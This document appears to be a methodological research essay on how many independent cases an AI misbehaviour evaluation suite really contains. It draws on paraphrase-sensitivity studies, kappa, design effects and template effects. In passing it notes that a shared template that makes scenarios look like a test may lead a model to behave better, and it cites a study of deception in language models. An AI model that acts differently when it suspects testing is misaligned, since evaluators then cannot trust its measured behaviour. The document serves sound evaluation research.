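Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its PC is 0.90. Independent variants would have a flip rate of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, but the actual flip rate is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. So ρ is 1 − 0.10/0.32, or about 0.69. Ten paraphrases of one question are then worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.69), or about 1.4 independent cases.

If a model misbehaves 5% of the time and its PC is 0.95, agreement is higher than in the first example but ρ is lower. Independent variants would agree 90.5% of the time, because most pairs would contain no misbehaviour. The flip rate is 0.05 instead of the 0.095 expected under independence, so ρ is about 0.47 and ten paraphrases are equivalent to 1.9 independent cases. When one variant of a scenario fails, another also fails about half the time, compared with one time in twenty if they were independent.

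The same 95% agreement can thus mean very different things in the running example of 20 scenarios with 50 paraphrases each:

| Misbehaviour rate | Agreement if variants were independent | ρ at 95% agreement | Effective cases in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.90 | 22 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.84 | 24 |
| 10% | 82% | 0.72 | 27 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.47 | 41 |
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.14 | 127 |

Fixed thresholds for consistency have this problem. *ProSA* generally treats a score below 0.1 as a sign of high robustness to prompts. A model that misbehaves at random in 5% of runs would score 0.095 and pass, although its results on the variants would be fully independent. Small errors in measured agreement also matter more when misbehaviour is rare. An error of one percentage point changes ρ by 0.02 at a misbehaviour rate of 50%, but by about 0.1 at a rate of 5%.

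If a study reports a flip rate but no overall rate, readers can calculate only an upper bound on ρ. The denominator 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, so ρ is at most one minus twice the flip rate. For the model that scored 60% in one format and 40% in another, the flip rate is at least 20%, so ρ across those two formats is at most 0.6 and could be zero. If a model never misbehaves in a suite, its results agree perfectly across variants, but ρ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

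Researchers who study agreement between human raters have long argued about this kind of correction. Their usual statistic, kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. For yes-or-no outcomes, the version called Fleiss' kappa equals ρ, apart from small-sample corrections. Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree, a "paradox" that *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces to cases where one outcome is very common. *Flip-Flop Consistency* therefore omits Fleiss' kappa and reports raw agreement. It also reports a measure of accuracy, because a model that gives the same answer to everything would have perfect agreement.

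Kappa's correction for chance agreement is the right one for counting test cases. The effective number of cases depends on whether failures fall in the same scenarios, and when failures are rare, raw agreement mostly reflects how rare they are. The correction can make kappa low even when raw agreement is high, so there is a reasonable case against using kappa to measure consistency. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, kappa gives raters no credit for correctly recognising that most cases belong to one class, and it tends to understate agreement on rare ones. Similarly, a model that behaves well in 97% of runs is consistent in a sense that its users care about.

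### Why ρ depends on the suite

Because ρ compares differences within scenarios with differences between them, it changes when the mix of scenarios changes, even if the model does not. In the example from the previous section, the model has a 40% chance of misbehaving on any variant of a risky scenario, and a quarter of scenarios are risky. A suite of only risky scenarios has a flip rate of 48%, exactly what independence would give, so ρ is zero. Adding three safe scenarios for every risky one lowers the flip rate to 12% and raises ρ to one third. The model now looks four times as consistent, and 1,000 prompts are equivalent to 58 independent cases instead of 1,000. The figure of 1,000, however, applies only to a population in which every scenario is risky.

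The reasoning data include a real case of this. Srikanth and colleagues chose problems spread evenly from those RoBERTa got confidently right to those it got confidently wrong, and later reweighted the results to match the original test set. On the dataset in the table above, RoBERTa's accuracy was 53.8% and its PC was 74.8% before reweighting, which gives a ρ of 0.49. Reweighting raised ρ to 0.62, with the same model and paraphrases.

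Models also differ on the same suite. In a test of deception with rephrased yes-or-no questions, *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that stronger models such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no", while weaker ones such as Llama 3.1 were closer to an even split. ρ is near zero if a model splits evenly on every question, and near 1 if it gives the same answer to every rephrasing of a question but its answers differ between questions.

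A tester should therefore estimate ρ separately for each model and suite. In medical statistics, *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* similarly recommends a separate estimate for each arm of a trial with yes-or-no outcomes, because the correlation depends on how common the outcome is. It also warns that estimates are often very imprecise when there are few clusters, so twenty scenarios would give only a rough value. Values borrowed from other studies need similar caution. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* offers its correlations for coding tests only as a guide to similar protocols at the same temperature.

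### What repeated runs add

A tester who runs each variant once cannot separate the variance due to wording from sampling noise. Single runs are still enough to estimate ρ between variants for a suite that will also run each variant once. Wording and noise both make a scenario's outcomes less alike, and the design effect depends on how alike the outcomes are, whatever makes them differ.

Chance variation in a model's responses does affect claims about wording. Most of the models that Srikanth and colleagues tested were classifiers that always give the same output for the same input, so "variance attributable to paraphrasing" was an accurate name. For a chat model that samples its responses, the same calculation would count chance variation as an effect of paraphrasing. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* reports that variation within the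 same model made up 10% to 34% of the variance.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much run-to-run variation can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts under eight sets of instructions. When Yorke reran the default setup unchanged, the overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Switching to new criteria that put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes. Without the reruns, all of that 26.9% would have looked like an effect of the new criteria. But rerunning each of the two setups unchanged altered about 20% of outcomes on average, 6.7 percentage points less than the switch did. Even that difference is not purely an effect of wording, because the new criteria also changed the basis for judging the answers.

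Yorke used temperature 0 and a fixed version of the model, yet reruns changed 2% to 7% of outcomes when the judge gave only a verdict and 18% to 21% when it reasoned first. Many researchers treat such settings as enough to rule out chance. Faghih and colleagues, for instance, relied on deterministic settings to attribute differences between paraphrases to the model itself. Misbehaviour tests often let a model reason or act at length, so testers should measure how much outcomes vary between reruns, even at temperature 0.

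*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) presents a statistical model with separate terms for the item, the prompt wording, the effect of each wording on each item, and the noise between repeated calls. The last two terms can be separated only by running each combination of item and wording more than once. For yes-or-no outcomes, sampling noise is half the flip rate between reruns of the same prompt, and wording variance is half the difference between the flip rate across variants and the flip rate across reruns.

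Suppose that a model misbehaves 10% of the time, that two variants of a scenario give different results 12% of the time, and that two runs of the same prompt differ 8% of the time. The total variance is then 0.09, of which 0.04 comes from sampling noise, 0.02 from wording and 0.03 from differences between scenarios. If a tester has run one variant of each of 20 scenarios, running the same prompts again raises the effective number of cases from 20 to about 26, while running a second paraphrase of each raises it to 30. A tester who attributed all the variance within scenarios to wording would expect the reruns to add nothing.

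With 50 paraphrases per scenario, neither option adds much, because the suite is already close to the limit that only new scenarios can raise. Messing found similar priorities on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, when the number of model calls was fixed. Running each question three times with one prompt produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the calls on new questions first, and on new wordings once the questions ran out.

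## What experiments on benchmark questions imply

The largest experiments on rewording use benchmark questions, because answers to many versions of a question are easy to score when the right answer is known. If we treat each question as a scenario and each wrong answer as misbehaviour, we can use the formulas for ρ and the design effect to convert the published figures into effective numbers of cases, or at least limits on them.

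### Variance within and between questions

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They took six multiple-choice benchmarks and altered every question in 15 ways, which belong to four families:

- word-level changes, such as typos, missing function words and split words
- padding, meaning quotation marks, spaces or blank lines before and after the question
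- added context, such as a persona or an emotional appeal
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

A language model checked 2,400 of the word-level changes most likely to damage a question and found only five that did.

For each model, the share of the variance in correctness that lay within questions equals 1 − ρ. This share was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones, so ρ was near 0.5 for most of the open-weight models and below 0.75 for the commercial ones. Ten variants of a question therefore count as about 1.8 independent cases for a model with ρ near 0.5, and as at least 1.3 for a commercial one.

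Very little of this variance comes from changes in the models' average scores. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest swings, with an average accuracy of 43% on the original questions, 22% with quotation marks around them and 47% after free paraphrasing. Yet the variance of its 16 averages is only about 0.004, while the total variance of its outcomes is about 0.24. Shifts in the average therefore explain less than 2% of the total, and the rest of the within-question variance comes from questions or benchmarks that changed in different ways.

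The figure of one half covers all 15 alterations, and paraphrasing did the least harm to most models. For the open-weight models, the worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average, and Llama 3.1 improved slightly. GPT-5 was an exception and lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a paraphrase by a language model may make a question easier by standardising the language. Typos lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by 7 to 9 points, and padding lowered it by up to 22. The typos were frequent, since by default each word had a 50% chance of getting one.

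A suite that only rephrases its scenarios may therefore have a ρ above 0.5, and fewer effective cases. The average scores don't show whether it does, and Romanou and colleagues did not publish the within-question share for paraphrases alone. Their figure also includes sampling noise.

### Agreement between templates

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, reached a very different conclusion about prompt sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that GPT-4o wrote by rephrasing the original prompts. The templates kept the same questions but varied the instructions and how they asked for the answer, for example by labelling the options with letters or numbers.

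People then scored a sample of the answers. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues drew 50 questions and took one model's answers under all 12 templates, which made 600 answers. They reported Fleiss' kappa for the agreement between templates and the share of questions with the same outcome under all 12.

| Benchmark | Model | Fleiss' kappa | Same outcome under all 12 templates | Independent cases in 12 templates |
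|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 0.77 | 86% | 1.3 |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 0.73 | 80% | 1.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 0.67 | 52% | 1.4 |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.73 | 66% | 1.3 |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.79 | 68% | 1.2 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.79 | 88% | 1.2 |

The last column uses kappa as ρ, since the two are nearly equal for yes-or-no outcomes. In *Rating experiments in forestry*, Pommerening, Pallarés Ramos and colleagues (2018) trace kappa to one-way analysis of variance. That method also supplies the usual estimate of ρ, according to *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*. With 50 questions and 12 templates, kappa and this estimate differ by less than 0.01 at the values in the table.

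The share of questions with the same outcome under every template ranges from 52% to 88%, but kappa varies much less. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 12 templates of a question count as only 1.4 independent cases, even though nearly half of the questions changed outcome under at least one template.

When Hua and colleagues combined all six samples, kappa rose to 0.81, higher than on any single benchmark. This is probably because the combined set mixes easy and hard benchmarks, which adds variance between questions.

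These kappas are rough estimates. Gemma-2 answered about 90% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly, so a sample of 50 would contain only about five that it usually got wrong. Each row also covers only one model, and neither model is recent.

### How scoring can create sensitivity

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from the scoring. One common method, log-likelihood scoring, selects the answer option to which the model assigns the highest probability and ignores what the model would write. Another method searches the response for an answer in a fixed format. Both can mark a model wrong when it would give the correct answer in another form, and that form may depend on the template.

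The study's clearest case is Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. When another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared the responses with the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to about half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

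This has a large effect on ρ. A standard deviation of 28 points between templates is a variance of about 0.08, and the total variance of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25. Differences between the templates' averages therefore made up at least about 30% of the variance, so ρ could not have been much above 0.7 even if nothing else had varied. With the language model as judge, differences between the templates' averages made up less than 0.1% of the variance.

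A scoring rule that misreads some formats makes the model's behaviour look more independent across variants than it is. The effective number of cases goes up, but the rate becomes less useful because it partly measures how often the scoring fails. Misbehaviour tests have the same problem if they detect refusals or threats by searching for stock phrases.

Fixed scoring rules can work well when they allow for different forms of an answer. For the mathematics benchmark, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and its results were as stable as those of the language-model judge.

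They conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence supports this for average scores and rankings, but less so for individual questions. People scored the answers used to calculate the kappas in the table, so rigid answer matching cannot explain why outcomes changed on 12% to 48% of the questions.

Later work has continued to find instability. Romanou and colleagues let models reason freely before answering, and scored only the option the model placed inside a special tag. This avoids log-likelihood scoring, but a program still has to find the tag, and some results suggest that it often failed. When the prompts included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 11% with quotation marks around the question, less than half of what guessing would give. A model that was merely confused would be unlikely to score so low, so many of its answers were probably missing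 or in the wrong form. Part of the within-question variance for the weaker models may therefore be the kind of artefact that Hua and colleagues describe.

Their coding results include another effect of this type. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level changes cut the score of Llama 3.3 70B from 48% to 2%. The models copied the split words from the prompt into their programs, which then failed to run even where the logic was right. These failures are weak evidence of how the model would respond to an ordinary paraphrase.

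*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how consistent language-model judges are, replies to Hua and colleagues that researchers who replace fixed rules with such a judge must still measure how sensitive it is to wording. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, with nearly the same results, and compared the judge's verdicts with people's. However, their judge was given the correct answer. Someone who asks a judge whether an agent's conduct was deceptive usually has no such answer to supply, so the judge's verdicts may well be less stable.

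### Rewording the questions themselves

Paraphrasing a scenario changes the description of the situation, whereas Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions around each question. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to paraphrased scenarios in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of almost 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, and left the answer options and their order unchanged. They then gave the original questions and the paraphrases to 34 models and always took the most probable answer, which removes most sampling noise.

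On average, a model chose the same option under all six wordings for about 70% to 85% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. A question was counted as inconsistent if the answer changed at all, even from one wrong option to another, so these figures set limits on ρ but don't determine its exact value.

Six wordings of a question form 15 pairs, and at most nine of them can disagree in outcome, when three answers are right and three are wrong. If 30% of questions received more than one answer, the flip rate is therefore at most 0.3 × 9/15, or 18%. The models were least consistent on RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark. At their accuracies there, independent wordings would give an average flip rate of about 43%. Across the 34 models, ρ on RACE is then at least 0.58, and ten paraphrases are equivalent to at most 1.6 independent cases. If only one of the six wordings gave a different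 answer on each unstable question, ρ would be at least 0.77.

Some very weak models inflate this consistency. Six of the 34 had almost identical accuracies on every benchmark, all between 22% and 27%. This would happen if all six chose the same option number for every question. Such a model is perfectly consistent and has a ρ of 1, because whether it is right depends only on where the correct option is placed. If these six models never changed their answers, leaving them out lowers the minimum for ρ on RACE to about 0.5.

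Lunardi and colleagues found a similar pattern across all the models. Accuracy and consistency were negatively correlated (−0.51) among models with up to 15 billion parameters and positively correlated (0.79) among larger ones. Capable models may therefore have a higher ρ than the average figures suggest, but raw consistency would rise with accuracy even if ρ stayed the same.

Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original wording. On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen the original questions in training. If so, part of the wording effect on public benchmarks comes from memorised text, and newly written scenarios would not show that part of the effect.

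Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested changes in vocabulary and sentence structure separately. They ran 23 models on three benchmarks, with one rewrite of each kind per question. On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average, and rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.6.

Score changes like these give only a maximum for ρ, and the true value could be much lower. GPT-OSS-120b, one of the most accurate models, scored 86.1% on the original MMLU questions and 76.4% after the synonym changes. The outcome must have changed on at least 9.7% of the questions, so ρ between the two versions is at most 0.68. The maximum for the rearranged sentences is 0.91.

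The synonym changes were also larger than a typical paraphrase. In one question about which approach expresses an idea of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". Someone who knows the theory by name might hesitate over the new wording, so the altered question tests something slightly different. This may be one reason larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU than small ones, since a model that never knew the term had little accuracy to lose. Messing would not treat the two versions as variants of one measurement, because variants must keep the inserted benchmark content the same.

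### Chance variation under a fixed prompt

The finding that ten judgements of one item can be worth as little as 1.07 independent ones comes from repeating the same prompt, not from rewording it. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Yichi Zhang and Ignacio Martinez of Google asked seven open-weight models whether an answer to a problem agreed with a reference answer. They used three versions of the prompt but analysed each separately, so the ten judgements of an item came from identical prompts, at a temperature of 0.7, and differed only by chance. On the main dataset, the correlation between these judgements ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

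The correlation between reruns is at least as high as ρ for paraphrases, so the range of 1.07 to 1.81 is a minimum for ten paraphrases of the same items. We can't tell from this range how much more the paraphrases would add.

Zhang and Martinez also calculated the correlations separately for truly correct and truly incorrect answers, which a misbehaviour tester would not normally do. This leaves out the difference between the two groups. The lowest correlation in the standard prompt condition was 0.50, for Qwen3-1.7B. If that model's errors fell equally on both groups, the correlation over all items together would be about 0.66, and ten judgements would count as 1.4 independent cases instead of 1.8.

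Chance may explain much of the within-question variance that Romanou and colleagues found in commercial models. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable models' reasoning is over repeated runs, left about a quarter of the variance in its results unexplained after accounting for the task, the question and the system. It attributes only about 1% of the variance to repetition, but that figure appears to cover only shifts that affect a whole run at once. Random changes on single questions would fall in the unexplained quarter, which is about as large as the within-question share for the commercial models.

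In other measurements, wording has a far larger effect than chance. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a robot at work and score its progress on an instruction. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.09 across ten calls with the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of it. Comparing the squares of these figures, which are variances, suggests that chance accounts for roughly 3% of the variation across paraphrases. The size of wording effects relative to chance therefore depends on the task.

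### Guessing and easy benchmarks

Multiple-choice questions have a source of variation that most misbehaviour tests lack. Suppose a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random among four options, with a fresh guess for every wording. If its overall accuracy is A, the variance within questions is 0.25 × (1 − A), and the total variance is A(1 − A). Therefore

ρ = 1 − 0.25/A

Guessing would give a model with 50% accuracy a ρ of 0.5, and one with 80% accuracy a ρ of 0.69, even if rewording never changed their answers to questions they knew. Llama 3.3 70B answered 66% of the unaltered questions correctly in the tests by Romanou and colleagues, so guessing alone could lower its ρ to about 0.62. This could account for most of the gap between 1 and the observed value of around 0.5.

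Real models probably guess less randomly than this. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, models kept the same answer on more questions than their accuracies would predict if they guessed afresh each time, so they must often have repeated the same wrong answer. An agent in a misbehaviour scenario has no list of options to guess from, so ρ could be higher in a suite of such scenarios than on a multiple-choice benchmark. In some scenarios, though, a model may still be almost equally likely to take either of two actions.

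The within-question share also varied by benchmark. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four. Romanou and colleagues attribute the higher shares to saturation. Many models already perform similarly on these two benchmarks, they argue, so robustness to wording is what still separates them. This is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA's questions are much harder, and guessing by the smaller models seems at least as likely an explanation there.

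High accuracy does not determine ρ in any case, because a model's few errors can still be either concentrated or scattered.

Letting a model reason before it answers does not reliably make its outcomes more consistent either. Under three kinds of word-level change, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 2.8 points of accuracy without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. When Lunardi and colleagues had models produce five lines of reasoning per question and took a majority vote, consistency across wordings fell by about 7%.

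### The two simple counts

Applied to the running example of 20 scenarios with 50 paraphrases each, these correlations give the following effective numbers:

| Source | What differs between versions | ρ | Cases in ten variants | Cases in 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, open-weight models | typos, padding, context, paraphrase | about 0.5 | 1.8 | 39 |
| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | the same | below 0.75 | over 1.3 | over 26 |
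| Hua and colleagues | instructions and answer format | 0.67 to 0.79 | 1.2 to 1.4 | 25 to 30 |
| Lunardi and colleagues, on RACE | wording of the question | at least 0.58 | at most 1.6 | at most 34 |
| Kostić and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120b on MMLU | synonyms in question and options | at most 0.68 | at least 1.4 | at least 29 |
| Zhang and Martinez | nothing (repeated runs) | 0.50 to 0.93 | 1.1 to 1.8 | 22 to 39 |

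Rewording changed some outcomes in every one of the rewording studies, which supports counting more than one test per scenario, but a count of 1,000 is far too high. For the prompts to be worth even 500 independent cases, ρ would have to be about 0.02. None of these results suggests a value near that, and the values calculated from older models in the data of Srikanth and colleagues are much higher, at 0.46 to 0.76.

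A count of 20 scenarios is much closer to the true number of independent test cases than a count of every prompt, even though the argument for it wrongly assumes that models treat all wordings of a question alike. If the true number is 39, counting only scenarios overstates the standard error by 40%, while counting every prompt understates it by a factor of five.

Misbehaviour is often much rarer than wrong answers are on these benchmarks, which could change the result considerably. On ARC-Challenge, a kappa of 0.77 at 90% accuracy means Gemma-2 had different outcomes under two templates on about 4% of questions. If two paraphrases of a misbehaviour scenario also differed 4% of the time, but the model misbehaved in only 3% of runs, ρ would be about 0.3. The 1,000 prompts would then be equivalent to a little over 60 independent cases.

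## Wording shared across scenarios

The design-effect formula assumes that the scenarios in a suite are independent, but scenarios that share some wording may not be. In that case, sensitivity to wording lowers the effective number of cases instead of raising it.

Suppose a tester puts every scenario in the same template, which opens with a stock paragraph about the assistant's job. If that paragraph makes the situation look like a test, the model may behave better in all the scenarios. A different opening might have made it behave worse in all of them. The suite's overall rate then depends partly on one choice of wording, no matter how many scenarios the suite contains.

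### Crossed and nested designs

A template's *average effect* is how much its misbehaviour rate over all scenarios differs from that of an average template. Its *interaction* with a scenario is the further difference it makes in that scenario alone. A template that raises the misbehaviour rate by 20 percentage points in half of the scenarios and lowers it by 20 in the other half has large interactions but no average effect.

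In a *nested* design, each scenario has its own paraphrases, so the running example of 20 scenarios with 50 paraphrases each contains 1,000 different wordings. In a *crossed* design, every scenario appears in every template. Crossing 20 scenarios with 50 templates also makes 1,000 prompts, but an unlucky choice of one template affects 20 of them.

If a crossed suite has S scenarios and T templates, and the tester runs each combination r times, the variance of the overall rate is

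Var(rate) = scenario variance/S + template variance/T + interaction variance/(ST) + sampling noise/(STr)

Template variance here means the variance of the templates' average effects. The formula divides the variance from each source by the number of times the suite samples that source. Messing uses a longer version that adds terms for temperature and for the model that judges the responses. It comes from generalizability theory, which psychologists use to decide how many raters, questions and occasions a test needs.

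A nested suite can't separate average effects from interactions, because no two scenarios share a wording. Both contribute to the wording variance, which the formula for nested suites divides by the total number of paraphrases. In the running example, the variance from average effects is therefore divided by 1,000. It would be divided by only 50 in the crossed version, and it would not be reduced at all in a suite that uses one template throughout.

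Real suites often mix the two designs. Migliarini and colleagues assembled their 1,000 prompts from 23 system prompts, 29 user messages and 55 ways of asking for the decision, so each part appears in many prompts. If the average effects of parts of the same kind had a standard deviation of 5 points, the choice of parts would add a standard error of about 1.6 points to the overall rate. With only one part of each kind, it would add 8.7 points.

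### One template for many scenarios

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs, averaged over all the templates a tester might have used, and the templates' average rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The outcome variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Templates account for 0.05² = 0.0025 of this, or less than 2%. The tester writes 200 scenarios, puts them all in one template and runs each once. Ignoring interaction, the variance of the measured rate is 0.16/200 + 0.0025/1 = 0.0033, and the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points.

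The coin-toss formula would give 2.8 points, which would be correct if every scenario had its own template, even if the template effects were just as large. The table also shows the coverage of the formula's 95% interval, which is how often the interval would contain the true rate over many repetitions with newly chosen templates.

| Suite | Standard error | Effective cases | Coverage of the coin-toss interval |
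|---|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, one template | 10.2 points | 15 | 91% |
| 200 scenarios, one template | 5.7 points | 48 | 67% |
| 2,000 scenarios, one template | 5.1 points | 62 | 27% |
| 200 scenarios spread over ten templates | 3.2 points | 152 | 91% |

Going from 200 scenarios to 2,000 barely improves the estimate, because one template limits the suite to 0.16/0.0025 = 64 effective cases. The coin-toss interval's coverage falls because the interval keeps narrowing around the rate for that one template. Spreading the original 200 scenarios over ten templates, 20 to each, triples the number of effective cases and takes no extra runs.

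We can also treat the template as a cluster of scenarios. The correlation between two scenarios in the same template is 0.0025/0.16, or about 0.016. This would be negligible in a cluster of ten, but in a cluster of 2,000 it makes the design effect 32.

In the running example, with a misbehaviour rate of 10% and a ρ of one third, the nested design gives 58 effective cases. If all 1,000 prompts start with the same system prompt, and the effects of such prompts on the average misbehaviour rate have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the number falls to about 22. A tester cannot detect this loss by rerunning prompts, adding paraphrases or grouping the results by scenario, because all the results share one system prompt.

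Adding template effects in percentage points is a simplification. If a model misbehaves 3% of the time, no template can lower the rate by more than 3 points, though one could raise it by much more. A standard deviation measured on a benchmark with 70% accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much templates change the rate of rare misbehaviour.

### The same problem in psychology

Clark's *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* applies to both templates and scenarios. *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs* (Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno, 2025) extends it to experiments on language technology, where researchers who use a single test set may claim too much about other texts.

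An experiment has a crossed design when every participant reads the same words. In a misbehaviour suite, scenarios correspond to participants and templates to words. The researchers in Clark's hypothetical example each used 20 words, but many suites use only one template.

Clark proposed a test that treats both participants and words as samples from larger populations. Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that treat only one of them as a sample in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. They found that the false positive rate could be at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases. Psychologists now usually fit a statistical model that includes both sources of variation. According to a recent tutorial, *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, such a model is no harder to run than one with a single source.

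### How far a template can move a whole test

The best-known evidence, now mainly of historical interest, comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023). In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they introduced FormatSpread, which searches for the formats in which a model scores highest and lowest on a task. They changed only features such as spacing, separators, capital letters and option numbering, and applied each format to the whole task. On one task, Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by 76 points between formats.

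Most gaps were far smaller. With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst formats across several models was 7.5 points. If format effects are roughly normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst of ten averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so the typical standard deviation was about 2.4 points. Trying more formats widens the gap but does not systematically increase the standard deviation.

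If a format helped or hurt all models equally, its effect would cancel out in comparisons between them. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's effects on different models were only weakly correlated, so most of the error remains. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least 2 points in one format, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least 2 points in another. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant with 1,000 test items, as in Clark's example.

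In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues collected about 5,000 paraphrased instruction templates for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. In an instruction to write a word without a given letter, changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average, but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46 points.

The listed scores for single templates on that task are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the task has one question per letter of the alphabet. With 26 questions, chance could move a score by about 10 points, but an average shift of 46 points is too large to be chance. Still, these edits were the most striking of many, and some other one-word changes had almost no effect on most models.

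In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples at the start of a prompt. They tried 30 characters, including commas, hash signs and line breaks, and used each one throughout a whole benchmark. Their means and standard deviations let us calculate an upper limit on the effective number of questions in a test that uses a single separator.

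| Model | MMLU: standard deviation across separators | MMLU: limit on effective cases | ARC-Challenge: standard deviation across separators | ARC-Challenge: limit on effective cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.8 points | 27 | not tested | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.0 points | 69 | 1.8 points | 780 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.7 points | 76 | 0.4 points | 13,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.1 points | 117 | 0.6 points | 5,600 |
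| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 points | 172 | 1.2 points | 1,800 |

The 5 points assumed in the worked example are therefore realistic for MMLU. For Llama 3.1 8B, the separator explains only about 0.6% of the variance in single answers, yet a score measured with one separator is no more precise than a score from 172 independent questions. On ARC-Challenge, the choice of separator hardly matters, so a tester cannot assume that a template effect measured on one suite will be similar on another.

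Two of the 30 separators account for much of the spread in GPT-4o's accuracy. It scored 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon, but between 61% and 79% with the others. Without those two, the standard deviation falls from 8.8 points to about 4.1. Su and colleagues scored the open models using the probabilities assigned to the answer options, but for GPT-4o they wrote a new rule for finding its answers after the software's original rule failed. Some of its shifts may therefore be scoring artefacts of the kind Hua and colleagues describe.

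The results also show how average effects differ from interactions between separator and subject. For each of the three smaller models, one separator was best in all four subject areas of MMLU, which suggests a strong average effect. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best separator was a dollar sign in science and mathematics, an exclamation mark in the humanities and a line break in the social sciences. Such interactions partly cancel out in a test that covers many subjects, but they would act like an average effect in a suite with only one kind of scenario.

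The order of examples or answer options can also affect results across a whole test. Su and colleagues cite 2022 work by Lu and colleagues in which reordering the examples changed accuracy a lot, and the best order for one model often didn't work well for another. They also cite a 2024 study by Bertsch and colleagues, which found that order mattered much less when models received hundreds of examples. Messing cites a 2024 study by Alzahrani and colleagues, which showed that small changes in the order of answer options could shift a model's MMLU ranking by as many as eight places.

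A misbehaviour suite has the same weakness if every scenario ends with a choice between two actions and lists the harmless one first. A model that tends to choose the first option will then look safer in every scenario. Randomising the order separately for each scenario turns this tendency into variation between individual prompts, which does average out.

Whether a template's effect counts as error depends on what the rate is meant to measure. Sclar and colleagues accept that a single format can be enough for people who build a product around that format. If a company always deploys a model with one system prompt, the rate under that prompt is the one it needs. *ReliableEval* (2025) treats a model's score more broadly, as a random variable over all rephrasings of a dataset's prompts that keep their meaning. On this view, a result from one template is a single draw, and its uncertainty must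 include the variation between templates.

### Small shares of the variance

Messing shows how coverage falls as a test grows, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' responses. Three language models judged 4,676 of these comparisons, each using five versions of the judging prompt. The target was the average result over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one combination had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. Intervals that allowed for differences between judges and prompts kept coverage at or above 95%.

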